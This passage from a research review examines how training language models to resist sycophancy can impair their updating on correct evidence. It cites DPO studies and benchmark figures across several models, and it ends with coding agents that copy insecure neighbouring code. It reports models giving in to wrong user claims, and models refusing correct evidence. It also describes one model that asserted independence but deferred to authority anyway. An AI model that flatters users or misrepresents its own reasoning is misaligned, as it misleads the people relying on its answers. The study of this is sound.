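Fine-tuning on examples of independent reasoning worked less well. In a sample of 50 answers, 89 per cent of those from the fine-tuned model included phrases about thinking independently, but only 12 per cent used relevant knowledge of the subject. In one answer, the model said it would not defer to authority, but it used no physics and chose the option the authority had recommended.

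### Does the model still learn from good evidence?

The cues so far have been bare assertions, which, unlike evidence, a model can often ignore without much loss. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models with DPO to keep a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. They then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer after receiving a note with relevant evidence.

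The worst trade-off occurred when Llama 3.1 8B verified a set of factual claims. After training, it gave in to the user 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected itself after seeing evidence 53.7 points less often. This loss is common but not inevitable, since on questions about lesser-known people and works the same model gave in 41.9 points less often and corrected itself 9.6 points more often.

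Training on both goals at once improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the seven failures came from Qwen3 8B, which rarely gave in to pressure before training. Preference training aimed only at resisting pressure made it give in more on all four datasets. DPO had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most wrong suggestions. In the consistency experiment, the share it resisted fell from 86 to 73 per cent.

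Current models show a similar trade-off, although we can't attribute it to a particular training method. Shapira and colleagues added claims to factual questions and measured how often models adopted them. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the added claim was correct. When the claims came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted them 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the same claims came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. A test that measured only sycophancy would favour Opus 5 and would not show that it also did not adopt most of the claims from the reliable source.

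A stubborn model loses less when it can find the answer itself. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 used a checking procedure, without any training, on school mathematics problems. It followed none of the wrong hints and accepted 88 per cent of the right ones. When it rejected a right hint, it solved the problem again from the start, which mostly used extra tokens rather than reducing accuracy. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the trade-off between giving in and correcting oneself also depends on how much a model may write before it answers. An objection with no evidence can prompt a model to find its own mistake if it can reason before answering.

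But a model can't work out by reasoning alone which names a project uses, how it reports errors, or that a customer changed an order yesterday. Good context also improves the quality of a model's work. In the web applications of Sun and colleagues, for example, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap came from the help of secure neighbouring code. Training that model to ignore neighbouring code would almost eliminate the gap, but the user would lose more from the missing help than they gained from avoiding the harm of insecure code.

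Developers could train a coding agent on both a secure and an insecure version of the same project, which would be the equivalent of a claim that is right half the time. They could reward the agent for code that passes its tests, withstands attacks and follows the project's conventions. An agent that copied everything in the project, or ignored all of it, would then miss part of the reward. Developers would have to test the agent on projects and kinds of flaw not seen in training to find out whether this worked, since resistance to one kind of cue has often failed to transfer to another.
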